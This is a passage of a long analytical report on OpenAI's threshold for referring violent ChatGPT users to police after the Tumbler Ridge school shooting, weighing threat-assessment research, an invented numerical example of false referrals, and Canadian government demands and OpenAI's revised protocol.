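Neither the meeting's exact date nor its outcome is public. The attendees may have agreed on criteria, postponed the question, or left it to someone more senior. They don't seem to have lowered the threshold for reporting. OpenAI used the word "imminent" in describing its practice on 26 August 2025, and it announced its first change to the reporting rules only after the shooting. By April 2026, OpenAI said it assessed higher-risk cases using "structured criteria", with help from mental health and behavioural experts on the difficult ones. That sounds like what the meeting was meant to produce, but the company has not linked the two.

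Particle.news noted that OpenAI responded to the May article by saying it had strengthened its referral rules. This is about what the company did in 2026, and leaves open whether its staff had asked for much the same thing a year earlier and been refused. It is also unclear whether the operations and product policy teams sided with the investigators, which would have left the lawyers in the minority, or with the lawyers, which would make the investigators a minority whose view looks stronger now because of the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

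Most of the ten cases are also unknown, and it is not known whether the Tumbler Ridge account was among them. It would have been an obvious choice, since OpenAI had banned the user in June and staff had already disagreed about calling the police. But OpenAI may have had many such accounts, and it may have chosen the cases before the ban or for some other reason.

Whether the shooter's account was among the ten cases would matter a good deal in court. If it was, OpenAI had a second chance to report the user, at a meeting held to decide when to make such reports, several months before the attack. If it was not, the meeting would still show that OpenAI's own investigators had warned that the company was reporting too few people, but not whether anyone had looked at this user again. The chat logs that Judge Corley ordered released can't settle the question, because they contain what the shooter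 wrote to ChatGPT, while the list of cases, if it still exists, would be in OpenAI's internal records.

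## What reporting more users would gain and cost

The investigators wanted more referrals and the lawyers feared too many, but both could have been right about the same accounts. The example below uses invented numbers to show how.

Suppose OpenAI staff review 1,000 flagged accounts, 5 of which belong to people who would later attack someone. With a strict threshold for reporting users to police, the reviewers would report 80% of the attackers and 5% of everyone else. With a lower threshold, they would report 95% of the attackers and 20% of everyone else.

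| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported | 80% of 5 = 4 | 95% of 5 = 4.75 |
| Other people reported | 5% of 995 = about 50 | 20% of 995 = 199 |
| Total referrals | about 54 | about 204 |
| Share of referrals that are right | about 1 in 13 | about 1 in 43 |

An investigator could point out that even 1 in 43 is a high chance of finding someone about to attack people, and that the strict threshold leaves one attacker unreported. A lawyer could reply that lowering the threshold adds about 150 referrals and, on average, finds less than one more attacker, which is about 200 extra false reports for each extra attacker reported. If the police stopped only half of the attackers they heard about, there would be about 400 extra false reports for each additional attack prevented.

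The two sides would still have to agree on how many unnecessary police visits are worth preventing one attack. Many people would accept 400 if each visit meant an awkward half hour at the front door, but fewer would if some ended with a teenager in handcuffs.

The results also depend heavily on how many of the reviewed accounts belong to attackers. If 50 in 1,000 did instead of 5, the same reviewers using the strict threshold would be right in almost half of their referrals. If only one in 1,000 did, they would be right in about one of every 63. OpenAI has not published an estimate of this number and may not have one.

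Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of messages. If OpenAI asked the same few people to prepare four times as many referrals, they would probably also make more mistakes per case.

### How often attackers reveal their plans

Most school attackers say something beforehand. The U.S. Secret Service's *Protecting America's Schools* (2019) examined 41 attacks at American schools from 2008 to 2017, with detailed histories for 35 of the attackers. Twenty-nine of those 35 (83%) had threatened someone or communicated their intent to attack, and 26 had shown worrying behaviour online. In 23 cases, classmates or adults saw something as serious as a threat or a weapon at school and didn't report it.

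Some of these witnesses were afraid, some didn't believe the attacker, and others misjudged "the immediacy or location" of the attack. OpenAI's reviewers faced a similar difficulty in June 2025.

The share is lower for mass shooters in general. *Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) studied 170 perpetrators in the United States from 1966 to 2019 and found that nearly half had leaked their plans. The Secret Service counted a wider range of threats and studied only school attacks, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Neither figure shows how many attackers would tell a chatbot, since all of these attacks happened before ChatGPT existed.

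People who plot attacks are often stopped because they talk about their plans. In a Secret Service study of averted school attacks, 75% of the plotters were discovered because they had communicated their intent, Barr reported for ABC News. *An evaluation of completed and averted school shootings* (Winch, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) compared 149 averted school shootings with 80 completed ones. With age, accomplices and motive accounted for, the odds of a plot ending in a shooting were about a sixth as high if the plotter had told someone other than the intended victims.

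That comparison probably overstates the benefit. The researchers used a database built largely from news reports, and a plot that nobody hears about rarely makes the news unless it succeeds. Still, a friend who hears about a plan can tell a teacher, but if a user tells only ChatGPT, nobody can step in unless OpenAI passes the information on. This is probably the best argument for the investigators' position.

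### How many people who make threats act on them

The Secret Service figures come from studying attackers after the fact, but OpenAI's reviewers have to predict from a worrying message what its author will do. Even if every attacker made threats, most people who make threats could still be harmless.

School threat assessment provides the best evidence on this. When a student makes a threat, a team that may include a school administrator, a psychologist and a police officer judges how serious it is and decides what to do. *Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,126 such cases from 1,692 Florida schools. An attack followed in 1,533 of them (10.9%), and 38 involved a serious injury.

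Most of these attacks were far less serious than a mass shooting. *BTAM* (Daviess, 2026), a research review for the nonprofit CNA, described another large study, of 166 schools in five states. Students in that study also attempted violence in about 10% of cases. Of the 234 attempts, 57 were averted, 102 caused no injuries and 7 caused serious injuries. In both studies, about 3 of every 1,000 cases led to a serious injury.

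The relevant rate therefore depends on what OpenAI is trying to prevent. Perhaps one in ten people who come to a school team's attention will commit an assault of any kind, but the rate for attacks that seriously injure someone is close to the 5 in 1,000 in the invented example. These rates are only a rough guide, because the school cases include young children and playground fights, while OpenAI's cases include adults whom no teacher knows.

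The teenagers in a Finnish study were closer to OpenAI's hard cases. *The copycat phenomenon after two Finnish school shootings* covers 77 adolescents whose doctors sent them for psychiatric evaluation after they threatened a school massacre. The researchers judged from the medical files that 14 (18%) clearly intended to do it, while 56 (73%) were only thinking about it passively. Twenty had made preparations, and only three had been joking. According to *Adolescents expressing school massacre threats online*, which studied the same group, 17 of the 77 made their threats online.

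Most of these teenagers were neither joking nor set on an attack, so neither category fits them well when reviewers have to sort users into "credible" and "not credible." A teenager who often thinks about killing classmates but hasn't decided to do it may not be a case for the police, but somebody should probably talk to them.

### How well trained assessors tell the difference

School teams commonly sort threats into "transient" ones, such as a remark made in anger, and "substantive" ones, which they judge to be serious. In the two large studies Daviess reviewed, students attempted an attack after 7% to 8% of transient threats and about 30% of the most serious substantive ones, such as threats to kill. So trained people can tell the groups apart to some extent.

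But many attacks come from the group the teams consider less dangerous, because it is much larger. At those rates, a school district with four transient threats for every substantive one would see about the same number of attacks from each group.

The teams' judgments may also be better than these figures suggest. When a team judges a threat serious, it tries to prevent the attack. Some students in the "substantive" group may not have carried out their threats because the team stepped in, which would make a correct judgment look like a mistake.

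Even a thorough assessment can fail. In one case the Secret Service described, 15 students had reported a fellow student for threats on a school bus, and he had talked about his "dream of killing students". Staff interviewed him, his family, his classmates and his teachers, and an officer who searched his home for weapons found only paintball guns. The school rated him 4 on a scale where 5 was the lowest risk, and he later carried out an attack.

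Cook (2026), in *BTAM*, probably describes the same case. Adults on a field trip overheard a California student threatening to shoot other students. About a year later, in early 2013, he shot a classmate. A jury later found the school negligent.

OpenAI's reviewers probably can't judge a user from a chat log as well as a good school team can judge a student it has met. This supports the lawyers' fear of false reports, but is also a reason for OpenAI to pass uncertain cases to someone who can find out more.

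### Can software find violent intent in chats?

Recent research on chatbot conversations doesn't show how often people who write threatening messages go on to attack someone, which is what OpenAI most needs to know.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, built detectors for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour that may put users at risk of psychological harm. On hand-labelled examples, the best one had an average precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76, meaning that about 86% of its detections were right and it found about 76% of what it was looking for. The detectors examine only the chatbot's replies, so they don't measure what the user intends.

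A similar detector for planned attacks also shouldn't be expected to reach 86% precision, because precision falls when the thing being detected is rarer. In the invented example, it fell when the number of attackers among the 1,000 accounts went from 5 to 1. A detector can do well on a test set with many clear examples and still produce mostly false alarms among hundreds of millions of users.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labels real chat logs and includes a category for users who express intent to physically harm others. The category covers explicit threats, planning details, named targets and requests for methods, but excludes fiction, video games and role-play. The Texas teenager who role-played school shootings would probably fall outside it, and so might some of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's "scenarios". But an angry outburst with no target or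 date would count. The rule is sensible for studying what people say to chatbots, but as a test of who is dangerous, it would miss some of the cases that worried OpenAI's staff and flag many people who were just furious.

If another AI model reads the messages, it may misjudge them. *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs* (2025) warns that earlier work often trusted language models' readings of violent text without checking whether the models could interpret the offline context. People often disagree about what counts as violent content, so the labels used to test a model may also be wrong.

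OpenAI has tested summaries that help ChatGPT keep track of safety risks across several conversations. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. They could help with users who spread a plan over many chats, but even an accurate summary of what a user wrote isn't enough to predict what the user will do.

### What a referral can achieve

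A Florida case shows the benefits of a referral. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by USA Today, describes a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst who told ChatGPT in detail how he would rape and kill his ex-girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and in May 2026 federal agents gave two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Deputies checked on the woman, who told them he had been harassing her by phone, text and social media since the breakup. The deputies arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to aggravated stalking, making written threats to kill and unlawful use of a phone, and received eight years' probation.

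The deputies spoke to the intended victim and compared the chats with the messages he had sent her, which OpenAI's reviewers could not do. Even if he would never have killed her, he was committing crimes against her that the referral helped to stop. The invented example leaves out this kind of benefit because it counts every report about someone who would not have carried out an attack as false.

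The man had told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) dates this threat to March. If that is right, the deadline had passed weeks before the sheriff's office received the logs. He had also claimed to have bought a rifle, a handgun and a shotgun, but his lawyer said he owned no guns. He gave a target, a method and a date, and the referral was worth making even though at least some of what he said was apparently untrue.

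A warning can also lead police or a court to take away someone's guns. *Reduced incidence of arrest following an extreme risk protection order* examined 683 cases in California from 2016 to 2019 in which courts temporarily barred people from having guns. About three-quarters of these people had a gun, and 97 cases involved threats of a mass shooting or threats against several people. The study reports fewer arrests after the orders, though arrests are only an indirect measure of whether the orders prevented shootings.

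OpenAI has said that its referrals are "making a positive difference", but it has given outsiders little evidence to check this claim. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted that the company did not say how many of the referrals had led to arrests or charges. OpenAI linked to two news reports as examples, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a farmer in Brazil.

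The Brazilian case is harder to judge. Authorities accused the man of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is not guilty. The referral may have saved the boy's life or led to the detention of a man who would never have acted violently.

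In both this case and the former analyst's, the police apparently received only the user's side of the conversation. A Florida officer noted that the records contained no replies from ChatGPT, and the Brazilian man's lawyer made the same complaint. Without the replies, an investigator can't tell how much of the violent content came from the chatbot. If OpenAI included them, it could reduce the harm of false reports without making fewer referrals.

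### The harm from false reports

Researchers have good evidence on what happens to students after a school assesses a threat. The National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency, reported that Virginia schools suspended students from school in 805 cases (43%), though nearly two-thirds of these suspensions were short. In Florida the figure was 26%, according to Daviess. Many of these students had made threats that their schools didn't consider serious.

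Police action was much rarer, following in 1% and 1.8% of cases in two large studies that Daviess reviewed. This is some evidence against the lawyers' fear that reporting a young person will often end badly. But a school's assessment team looks at the threat first and handles most cases itself, while an OpenAI referral goes straight to law enforcement. Before threat assessment became common, many American schools punished every threat automatically, and Daviess mentions a 10-year-old who was arrested after adults mistook jokes for serious threats.

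Punishment doesn't reliably make anyone safer, either. The Secret Service concluded that "punitive measures are not preventative". Of the 35 attackers in its study, 18 had been suspended in the five years before the attack, and eight had been arrested or charged at school.

More referrals would also send police to people in a mental health crisis. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% express suicidal intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so those shares were roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Some of them will write frightening things about other people, but few will attack anyone. *Assessing violence risk in first-episode psychosis* found that 11% of 1,145 people assessed by mental health services for early psychosis committed some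 recorded violence within a year.

A police visit to someone who is paranoid or suicidal can go badly wrong, especially if the officers expect a would-be mass killer. The concern is reasonable, but OpenAI has not reported how often its referrals have led to this, and there is no public evidence on how large the harm is.

The effect on what people tell ChatGPT is even less certain. According to Smith, Altman said in the Theo Von interview that young people especially use it "as a therapist, a life coach". If users expect OpenAI to call the police, some may stop mentioning violent thoughts. OpenAI would then get no warning, and ChatGPT couldn't calm them down or suggest getting help.

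Research on schools offers some indirect support for this worry. *Teacher and Peer Responses to Warning Behavior in 11 School Shooting Cases* cites a survey of 7,318 Virginia students, who were more willing to tell an adult about a threat if they felt their teachers supported them. But the survey asked about reporting other people's threats. The Tumbler Ridge shooter reportedly kept writing about violence to ChatGPT after OpenAI closed the first account, so at least one dangerous user was not easily deterred. The people who stop confiding may mostly be those who were never going to hurt anyone. If so, they would suffer a real loss, but attacks would not become harder to detect.

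### Geist's case for transparency

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argued in March 2026 against requiring AI companies to report more of their users. He distinguished between banning dangerous answers from a chatbot, which restricts the product, and making a company monitor what its users say. If the law set a low threshold for reporting, police could investigate people for things they wrote in private.

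He also doubted that such a rule would stop at chatbots. Technology companies carry people's emails and text messages and store their documents, so the same reasoning could apply to nearly everything anyone writes. Geist wanted the government to make companies publish their standards for when to go beyond banning a user, and how many disclosures they make to police each year. If the standards proved too strict, the government could then develop uniform ones that balanced safety and privacy better.

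Geist acknowledged that, in hindsight, reporting the Tumbler Ridge shooter would have been better than only banning the account. But he thought OpenAI should be judged on its processes and whether it followed them.

This last point is the weakest part of his argument. OpenAI wrote the process itself, and a company can follow its own rule even when the rule is bad. Publishing the rule would not have helped by itself either. If OpenAI had announced early in 2025 that it reported only credible and imminent risks, its reviewers could still have decided in June that this user did not pose one.

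The worry about surveillance is also less persuasive for these accounts. OpenAI already scans conversations, and its staff had read this user's messages. Reporting the user would have further invaded their privacy, but it would not have required the company to monitor anyone new. The Secret Service recommends that the "threshold for intervention should be low", because so many attackers give warnings that nobody acts on.

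Geist's position is stronger against a law than against a voluntary change by OpenAI. If a company faced penalties for missed threats but none for false reports, it would have good reason to scan more messages and report almost anyone who seemed alarming. The Secret Service's advice doesn't justify either practice, because it was about schools finding and helping students in distress, which is very different from a company sending names to the police.

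OpenAI could also help settle the argument over the threshold by publishing how many accounts its staff reviewed, how many it referred and what the police found. Outsiders could then replace some of the invented numbers with real ones. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but according to Rijo it has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans. OpenAI would also need to follow up on the users it didn't refer, because a count of referrals alone can't show how many attackers it missed.

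### Options between silence and a police report

OpenAI could tell a teenager's parents. Since July 2026, it has notified parents when it closes a teenager's account linked to theirs for breaking its rules on violence, according to Bot Mutiny. A parent may know whether the teenager is writing a novel or has stopped going to school, and can lock up any guns in the house. Among the school attackers the Secret Service studied, most of those who used guns got them from the home of a parent or another close relative.

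But parents don't always act. Of the 77 adolescents in the Finnish study, 38 had parents who took the massacre threat seriously, 19 had parents who dismissed it, and 18 had parents who were unsure. Fifteen of the 35 American attackers had parents who had already heard about their alarming behaviour. A parent may also be in danger. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed family members before going to the school.

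A crisis service is better suited than the police to help someone who is desperate but hasn't decided to attack. Peterson and colleagues found that mass shooters who leaked their plans were more likely to have been suicidal or in counselling, and suggested that leaking is often a cry for help. In the Finnish study, 24 of the teenagers had fantasies of killing others and then themselves. ChatGPT can show a user a helpline number without telling anyone who they are, so showing it to someone who doesn't need it does very little harm.

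A helpline only helps if the user calls it, and in the Finnish study, 44 of the 77 adolescents opposed psychiatric evaluation or treatment. Care also doesn't guarantee safety, since half of the attackers in the Secret Service study had received some mental health service before the attack. A helpline is worth offering to nearly everyone who writes about wanting to kill people, but OpenAI shouldn't treat it as a substitute for looking into the most worrying cases.

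OpenAI could send a specialist threat-assessment team the cases that are too serious to ignore but too uncertain for the police. The team would check records, contact people who know the user and decide what to do next. The clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material similarly reviews OpenAI's reports before passing them to police.

In the same invented example, suppose OpenAI used the lower threshold but sent all 204 cases to such a team. If the team recognised 90% of the real attackers and cleared 90% of everyone else, it would refer about 24 people to the police, about 4 of them attackers. The strict threshold without the team also caught 4 attackers, but it sent police to 54 people, more than twice as many.

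These success rates are generous, given how many attacks in the school studies followed threats that trained teams had considered transient. The team would also learn private things about 199 people who were not going to attack anyone. It would need staff who could reach users in many countries. It would also need the legal right to see police or medical records, which a private contractor working for OpenAI would not normally have.

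Even so, a team like this would have given OpenAI a sensible place to send the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. The reviewers would only have had to decide that someone who could check the user's history should look at it, not that an attack was imminent.

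## February and March 2026: Canada's demands and the first change to the reporting rules

OpenAI contacted the RCMP about the shooter's account before the public knew the account existed. The day after the attack, company officials met a representative of the British Columbia government to discuss possibly opening an office in Canada, a meeting they had arranged weeks earlier. Nobody from OpenAI mentioned the account. On 12 February, the company asked the province how to contact the RCMP, and the province's director of policing connected them, according to Global News' *Federal government raises concerns over OpenAI safety measures after B.C. tragedy* (2026).

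OpenAI's silence on 11 February is weak evidence that the company was hiding anything, although it looks bad. The officials discussing an office may not have known about the account, and the company may not yet have connected it to the shooter. It also makes sense to take evidence to the police before telling politicians. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, later credited OpenAI with coming forward and not trying to "cover it up after the fact", although he called its failure to come forward earlier a "colossal, horrific mistake".

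OpenAI had a process for referring dangerous users to police, but its request for contact details suggests that two days after the mass shooting it still needed the provincial government's help to reach Canada's national police force.

The Wall Street Journal made the account public on 20 February. An RCMP spokesman, Kris Clark, called its headline about employees who "raised alarms" months earlier "somewhat misleading", iNFOnews reported. Readers could have thought the police had ignored a warning, when the employees had raised the alarm only inside OpenAI. The next day, Eby said police were seeking orders to preserve any evidence held by social media and AI companies, according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

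### The ministers' meeting

Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 24 February to explain how it decided when to call the police. Three other ministers attended: Sean Fraser (justice), Gary Anandasangaree (public safety) and Marc Miller (culture). Solomon said afterwards that the ministers had expressed their "disappointment". He said OpenAI had offered no "substantial new safety measures" but had promised to return with proposals (CFJC Today, *Federal officials express 'disappointment' after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting*, 2026).

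The ministers did not discuss the shooter's chats because the RCMP was still investigating. Solomon said he did not know the details and was not asking OpenAI for them. The ministers therefore demanded a better way of deciding when to refer users to police without having read the shooter's messages. They knew OpenAI had not reported the user, but they had no good way to tell whether the rule was too strict or the staff had applied it badly.

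Fraser said there were issues with how OpenAI assessed whether a threat was credible and imminent, and that these assessments could prevent tragedies "if properly administered". He seemed to suspect a problem with how staff applied the test. Anandasangaree said the company had been open about its practices and was cooperating with the investigation, but that many questions remained unanswered.

On 25 February, Fraser said the ministers expected changes and that "if they're not forthcoming very quickly, the government's going to be making changes", as Osman reported in *Feds threaten legislation unless OpenAI makes changes following B.C. killings* (2026). Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures or be forced to* (2026) called this a threat to legislate. Solomon said the government had expected "concrete solutions" at the meeting, according to CFJC Today's *Ministers raise prospect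 of new AI safety regulations as shooting questions mount* (2026).

The government would have struggled to carry out this threat quickly. It was drafting bills on privacy and online harms, but had not decided whether either would cover chatbots. Ministers still hadn't decided this for the online harms bill at the end of April, Karadeglija (2026) reported. An earlier online harms bill had failed to become law before the 2025 election. The prospect of a law may still have influenced OpenAI, which sent its proposals two days after the meeting.

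A reporting law would also be difficult to write. Emily Laidlaw, who studies cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told The Canadian Press that in 2021 Canada had considered requiring online companies to report to police, but dropped the idea after strong opposition. She thought police should hear about serious threats even when they weren't imminent, but warned that police could not handle reports of every suspicion, which would include a lot of harmless behaviour. Geist, who objected to mandatory reporting, wanted to start with transparency instead. The Conservative MP Michelle Rempel Garner said her party was open to working on a bill, but not at the expense of free speech.

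Taylor Owen, a McGill University researcher on the government's expert panel on online safety, objected to using the threat of a law to get companies to regulate themselves. He argued that regulation should make sure companies comply, as Osman reported in *OpenAI pledges stronger safety protocols* (2026). His concern is reasonable because a company that changes its rules under political pressure can change them back when the pressure fades.

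### The revised referral protocol

O'Leary replied for OpenAI in a letter to Solomon of 26 February. Osman described the letter as a promise of "immediate changes" following the ministers' criticism, but O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made the most important change, to its rules for police referrals, "over the past several months".

Under the old protocol, reviewers looked for a credible and imminent risk, and the absence of a concrete plan in the chats seems to have counted heavily against a referral. O'Leary described two changes in the new protocol, both as already in effect. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases, and the criteria allowed for users who never mention a target, method or date but may still pose a "potential risk of imminent violence". Law enforcement experts had also helped to refine the criteria, but she did not include them among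 those helping with individual cases.

OpenAI therefore kept the word "imminent" and mainly changed what reviewers could accept as evidence that a threat was imminent. Suppose a user writes every night about shooting his classmates and mentions a rifle, but never says when he would do it. Under the old protocol, a reviewer might have banned him without referring him to the police, because he had described no plan. Under the new one, the reviewer could decide that someone this fixated might act soon, and refer him.

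It is unclear how many more users this would affect. Read literally, "potential risk" is a very low bar, because almost anyone who writes about killing people poses some risk of doing it, though OpenAI presumably did not mean to report all of them. The letter only summarizes the criteria, so a lot still depended on the judgment of reviewers and the experts advising them.

O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would work further on the criteria with the Canadian government and experts, taking into account the shooting and "the Canadian context". That work would include how OpenAI assesses imminent and credible risk, and transparency about its reports to police. She did not commit to publishing any particular figures.

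### When OpenAI changed the rules

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in the outside experts "several months ago". The shooting was 16 days before her letter, so if her account is right, OpenAI brought them in before the shooting. She did not give a date for the new criteria, which OpenAI may have finished in the autumn of 2025 or continued revising until shortly before she wrote. These changes came before Altman's apology, which CFJC Today's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman 'deeply sorry' over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 24 April.

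The exact date the new criteria took effect matters because OpenAI still had the shooter's account in its records of banned users. If the criteria were in force before 10 February, OpenAI would have reported the shooter under its own rules had it rechecked the case, but it did not. An account that about a dozen employees had discussed would have been an obvious one to recheck, although companies often apply new rules only to new cases, and reviewing old ones takes time.

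An autumn date would also mean that OpenAI loosened its criteria soon after the summer meeting about ten cases. The investigators might therefore have won part of the argument before the shooting, although O'Leary did not mention the meeting or any disagreement among staff.

If the main change was already in place, it is a little odd that the ministers left the Ottawa meeting so dissatisfied. OpenAI's representatives may have explained the change badly, or the ministers may not have counted it because they had asked for something new. The two accounts don't contradict each other, since Solomon complained specifically about the lack of *new* measures.

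### Would OpenAI have reported the June account?

O'Leary wrote that, under the revised protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025 to police "if it were discovered today".

This amounts to an admission that the old threshold excluded a user whom OpenAI now thinks it should report. It also suggests that the June decision was more than one reviewer's mistake, since a careful reviewer could have made the same choice about a similar user under the old rule. O'Leary did not say that staff had misapplied that rule.

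Her claim is hard to test, because she already knew what the user had gone on to do. After a shooting, any company would be tempted to say that its current rules would have caught the shooter. A fairer test would be to mix the June chats with 99 other old cases, remove the names, and have reviewers apply the new rule without knowing which users had later attacked anyone. The rule would look impressive if they referred the shooter and five others, but much less so if they referred the shooter and 80 others, because it would then have found the shooter mainly by reporting nearly everyone.

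### The other commitments in the letter

O'Leary's other commitments were mostly for future changes. OpenAI would set up direct points of contact with Canadian police, as the ministers had requested. This addressed a real problem, since OpenAI had needed British Columbia's help to reach the RCMP earlier that month. A known contact could save hours when a user seems about to attack someone. It could also help get a report to the right local force, since many Canadian cities have their own police. But it would not have changed the result in June 2025, because OpenAI decided not to make a report.

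O'Leary also promised that OpenAI would improve its system for detecting banned users who return, which had missed the shooter's second account. She said it would give priority to the "highest risk offenders", but didn't explain how OpenAI would make these changes. Matching accounts can be difficult when someone uses a new email address or a shared computer, and a system that matches them too readily could ban a sibling who uses the same laptop. Giving priority to people banned for violence is sensible because failing to detect one of them could lead to deaths, while a returning spammer is mostly a nuisance.

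In the letter, O'Leary also committed OpenAI to "periodically assessing" a different kind of threshold, the one that automated systems use to decide which messages to flag for possible violence. OpenAI could keep that commitment without changing these thresholds. Lowering them would give human reviewers more accounts to read, including some dangerous ones that the systems currently miss, but probably many more belonging to people who pose no threat, such as novelists and angry teenagers.

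O'Leary also promised to improve ChatGPT's replies to people who are in distress or asking for something OpenAI prohibits. ChatGPT was already supposed to direct users to help. OpenAI would add support specific to the user's country or region, such as a local helpline when it knows where the user is. A desperate teenager in a remote town is more likely to call a service that covers the area than a foreign number, so the change could be useful even though it would not alert anyone else to the danger.

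Finally, O'Leary said OpenAI would welcome working with the government to bring together local groups and other companies to agree on best practices for referrals, including for young users. This was the least definite item in the letter but potentially an important one, because a dangerous user whom OpenAI bans can switch to another company's chatbot. Solomon said that week that the government had not yet met Google, Meta or Anthropic about their procedures, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* (2026).

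### What Altman agreed to on 4 March

Solomon replied on 27 February that the letter lacked "a detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice". He wanted to know how OpenAI's staff reviewed cases and applied the threshold, and whether their decisions took account of Canadian practice (Global News, *AI minister wants more clarity on OpenAI's changes after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). His criticism was fair, because O'Leary had set no deadlines and had not said who would make the final decision on a referral.

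Solomon then took his questions to Altman, who had not yet commented publicly on the shooting, according to Global News' *OpenAI's Sam Altman to meet AI minister, B.C. premier over safety changes* (2026). They spoke by video on 4 March. Altman agreed to some measures already in the letter, including the contact with the RCMP and the referrals to local support services. Ernst quoted the minister's statement about Altman's other commitments in *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon*.

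The most significant new promise was to review old cases. Solomon said he had asked OpenAI to apply its new standards to cases it had already flagged and to tell the RCMP about any it should have referred, and that Altman had confirmed this was under way. OpenAI's spokesperson did not specifically confirm the review to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*), and the company declined to comment on the request for Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026), so the promise is known only from the minister's account of a private call.

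The size of the review is also uncertain. Solomon's statement referred to "previously flagged cases", while Osman reported that Solomon wanted OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year. Automated systems flag messages that lead to no more than a warning, so rechecking every message could involve far more work. The sensible place to start would be accounts that OpenAI had banned for violence without telling police.

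A review like this could find people who are still dangerous. It would also measure how much the rules had changed. If OpenAI reread 500 old cases and referred three more, the old and new thresholds would be nearly the same in practice, while 200 more would mean it had held back many cases it now considered worth reporting. But Solomon spoke only of reports to the RCMP and did not say whether OpenAI would also recheck users in other countries, such as the Texas teenager who role-played school shootings.

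There are two accounts of Altman's promise about Canadian experts. In the written statement, OpenAI committed to "assess how" it would include Canadian privacy, mental health and law enforcement experts in reviewing high-risk cases involving Canadians. CBC News' *OpenAI CEO expressed 'horror and responsibility' over ChatGPT's ties to Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported Solomon as saying that Altman had agreed to let Canadian experts into the company's safety office. The written statement is safer to rely on, and it commits OpenAI only to considering how to include the experts. Outside experts might recognise a Canadian place name or know which local service could check on someone, but they would be reading private conversations, so OpenAI would have to decide what they could see.

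OpenAI also agreed to give the government a full report on its new systems for finding high-risk users and people who return after a ban. Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a government research body, to examine the company's "model" and advise him. He probably meant more than the AI model behind ChatGPT, since testing that would reveal little about how employees decide to call the police. On 10 April, he said the institute now had access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report, according to meadowlakeNOW's *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). This was an improvement on February, when ministers had only the company's description of its rules.

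OpenAI is not known to have promised Parliament itself anything in March. Senator Katherine Hay raised the case in the Senate on 11 March, but she put her question to the government's representative, according to the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Regulations* (2026). British Columbia's chief coroner had meanwhile announced an inquest that would consider the role of AI, and the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said she hoped OpenAI would take part, according to paNOW's *OpenAI agrees to strengthen safeguards following B.C. mass shooting* (2026).

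### British Columbia asks for a duty to report

Eby had called O'Leary's letter "cold comfort" for Tumbler Ridge and said AI companies could not be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds. On 5 March, he and the town's mayor, Darryl Krakowka, spoke with Altman and O'Leary. Eby asked for an apology to the community and for OpenAI's support in calling for a national duty to report, with one minimum threshold for all AI companies, according to Q107's *B.C. premier says OpenAI CEO is prepared to apologize to Tumbler Ridge*.

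Altman agreed to apologise. Eby said Altman also agreed to the second request, to work with the province on recommendations to the federal government for an effective standard that companies could implement. OpenAI confirmed both commitments in a statement to CTV News, which reported them in *OpenAI CEO agreed to apologize to Tumbler Ridge community, says B.C. premier*. The second commitment still left OpenAI plenty of room to argue for a high threshold, because it could support mandatory reporting in principle while opposing any particular rule as unworkable.

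Eby's staff had compared the reporting standards of AI companies operating in Canada, and he suggested that OpenAI's were better than its competitors'. He still considered them insufficient, because companies could still choose not to report. He had argued in February that a legal threshold for reporting would also protect companies from privacy complaints, since they would be following the law.

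Eby and OpenAI disagreed about who should weigh the evidence. OpenAI had responded to the June case by giving its reviewers looser criteria and more expert help. Eby thought a company with information that someone was going to cause harm should have to give it to the police and let them decide what to do, without "a panel of experts that deliberates it internally".

But under Eby's rule, someone at OpenAI would still have to decide whether a user's violent "scenarios" were information about a coming attack or just a story. Punishing companies for missed threats could bring the flood of reports that Laidlaw warned about, but a law limited to attacks that were clearly coming could miss a user like the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

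## April to August 2026: the apology, the published safeguards and the official response

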